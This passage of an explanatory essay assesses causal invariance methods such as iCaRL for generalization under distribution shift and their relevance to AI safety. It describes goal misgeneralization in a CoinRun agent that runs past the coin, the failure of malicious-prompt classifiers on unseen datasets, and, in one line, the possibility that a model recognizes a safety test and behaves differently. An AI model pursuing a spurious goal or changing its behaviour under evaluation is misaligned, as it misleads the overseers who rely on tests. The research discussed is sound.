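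This is a fair defence of the theory, but it gives little reassurance to anyone who wants to apply it. Nastl and Hardt chose the features carefully and still ended up with unstable ones, and a practitioner would face the same hidden factors.

Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the causal predictor performs better once the influence of the other features changes sign. However, their equation generates the target from those "non-causal" features, so taken literally, it makes them causes too. The simulation is therefore better evidence for dropping unstable features than for finding causes.

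The choice of benchmarks may also favour ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ERM often does best on popular benchmarks because these lack shifts that make spurious correlations harmful. Such benchmarks cannot test how well a method works under those shifts.

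If the σs in the three-variable model introduced earlier are variances, the two-variable predictor trained at σ₃ = 0.2 has an error of (1 + 25σ₃)/36 in a new environment. The causal predictor's error is always 1, so the shift must raise σ₃ above 1.4, seven times its training value, before the causal predictor does better. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, causal features likewise did better only under strong shifts.

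In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) worked out when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled examples from the new environment are available. They give two reasons why invariance methods often perform worse than ERM on realistic benchmarks: the invariant features usually cannot be identified from the training environments, and they may predict poorly even if they are identified.

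In their linear setting, partial causal knowledge supplies several candidate feature sets, and the new examples help to choose among the resulting predictors. The choice is reliable only if the best candidate beats the others by a wide enough margin. The required margin is inversely proportional to the number of new examples, so a margin of 0.01 requires about a hundred examples, up to a constant factor. No algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates if the margin is smaller than required. When the margin is large enough and training data is plentiful, causal knowledge can greatly reduce the number of new examples needed for an accurate predictor. Causal knowledge helps most when the new environment is very different, because large shifts produce large margins.

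### The argument for AI safety

AI safety researchers worry about large shifts because a system can behave well in training for reasons that no longer hold in deployment. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by training an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something that merely accompanied the intended goal in training.

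The end of the level was a spurious cue, like pasture in the cow photographs. Methods such as IRM and iCaRL rely on differences between training environments, so they could have separated this cue from the coin only if the coin's position had varied. It never did, so the coin and the end of the level predicted the reward equally well in every environment.

Invariance methods have also had little success with language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One classifier, built on Llama-3.1-8B, was 8.4 percentage points less accurate on datasets left out of training than on familiar ones. Seven standard remedies, including DANN and several ways of reweighting the data, changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The tuning was not exhaustive, and the 0.7-point gain came on a different model.

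This is probably because the signals that identify a prompt's dataset overlap with those that mark it as malicious, so removing one damages the other. iCaRL's first phase is designed to separate overlapping signals, and none of the seven remedies uses the full causal version of this separation. But Lu and colleagues used at most 50 latent variables in their image tests, whereas a language model's internal states have thousands of dimensions.

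A safety test can itself be an unrepresentative environment, if a model recognizes the test and behaves differently than it would in ordinary use.

Even when all its assumptions hold, iCaRL's guarantee covers only shifts that leave the relation between the causes and the target, P(Y | Pa(Y)), unchanged. The causes may change a great deal. But if a new attack technique makes a once harmless kind of prompt dangerous, the relation between the prompt and the label has changed, and a classifier that used to label such prompts correctly will now mislabel them.

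The guarantee also does not cover the choice of target. A predictor of human approval might be accurate in every environment and still be a bad guide to action if people sometimes approve of things that harm them.

### Lu's path to safety research

Lu and colleagues presented the iCaRL papers of 2021 and 2022 as work on generalization, not AI safety. Lu, Hernández Lobato and Schoelkopf did the same in a 2022 workshop paper, *Invariant Causal Representation Learning for Generalization in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, which extends the approach to systems that learn from demonstrations or rewards. Such systems need policies, which choose actions, and often models of how the world responds. Lu and his co-authors built invariant versions of both and proved that they generalize to unseen environments under what they call mild assumptions about how environments change. The problem is close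 to the one in CoinRun, but the paper's abstract does not mention safety.

Lu's doctoral thesis, *Learning Causal Representations for Generalization and Adaptation* (Lu, 2022), also deals with adaptation. For reinforcement learning, Lu separated the factors specific to one environment from those shared by all, so that a policy can adjust to a new environment from a few samples, without further policy optimization. The policy can then use information specific to the new environment, which a purely invariant predictor would ignore.

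In *Towards AI-45° Law*, part of Lu's later work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) classified safety techniques using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions about association, intervention and counterfactuals. They placed supervised fine-tuning under association, human feedback and interpretability under intervention, and world models under counterfactuals. They used the ladder mainly to organize the field, whereas causes in iCaRL are variables that generate the data. Yang and colleagues say that current models have "limited generalization capabilities" and may therefore fail to reflect human values, but they do not propose invariant prediction as a remedy.

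Lu also co-wrote *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper closer to the concerns behind iCaRL. *R²AI* describes alignment methods such as fine-tuning and human feedback as "static and correlation-based" and says they protect against known risks but need continual updates as tasks and attacks change. It lists causal reasoning among the mechanisms that could keep an adapting system within its safety criteria. Sun and colleagues regard distribution shifts as inevitable in open-ended environments and want systems to keep learning from them after deployment. iCaRL, by contrast, fixes its predictor in training and relies on the choice of variables to keep it working when the distribution shifts.
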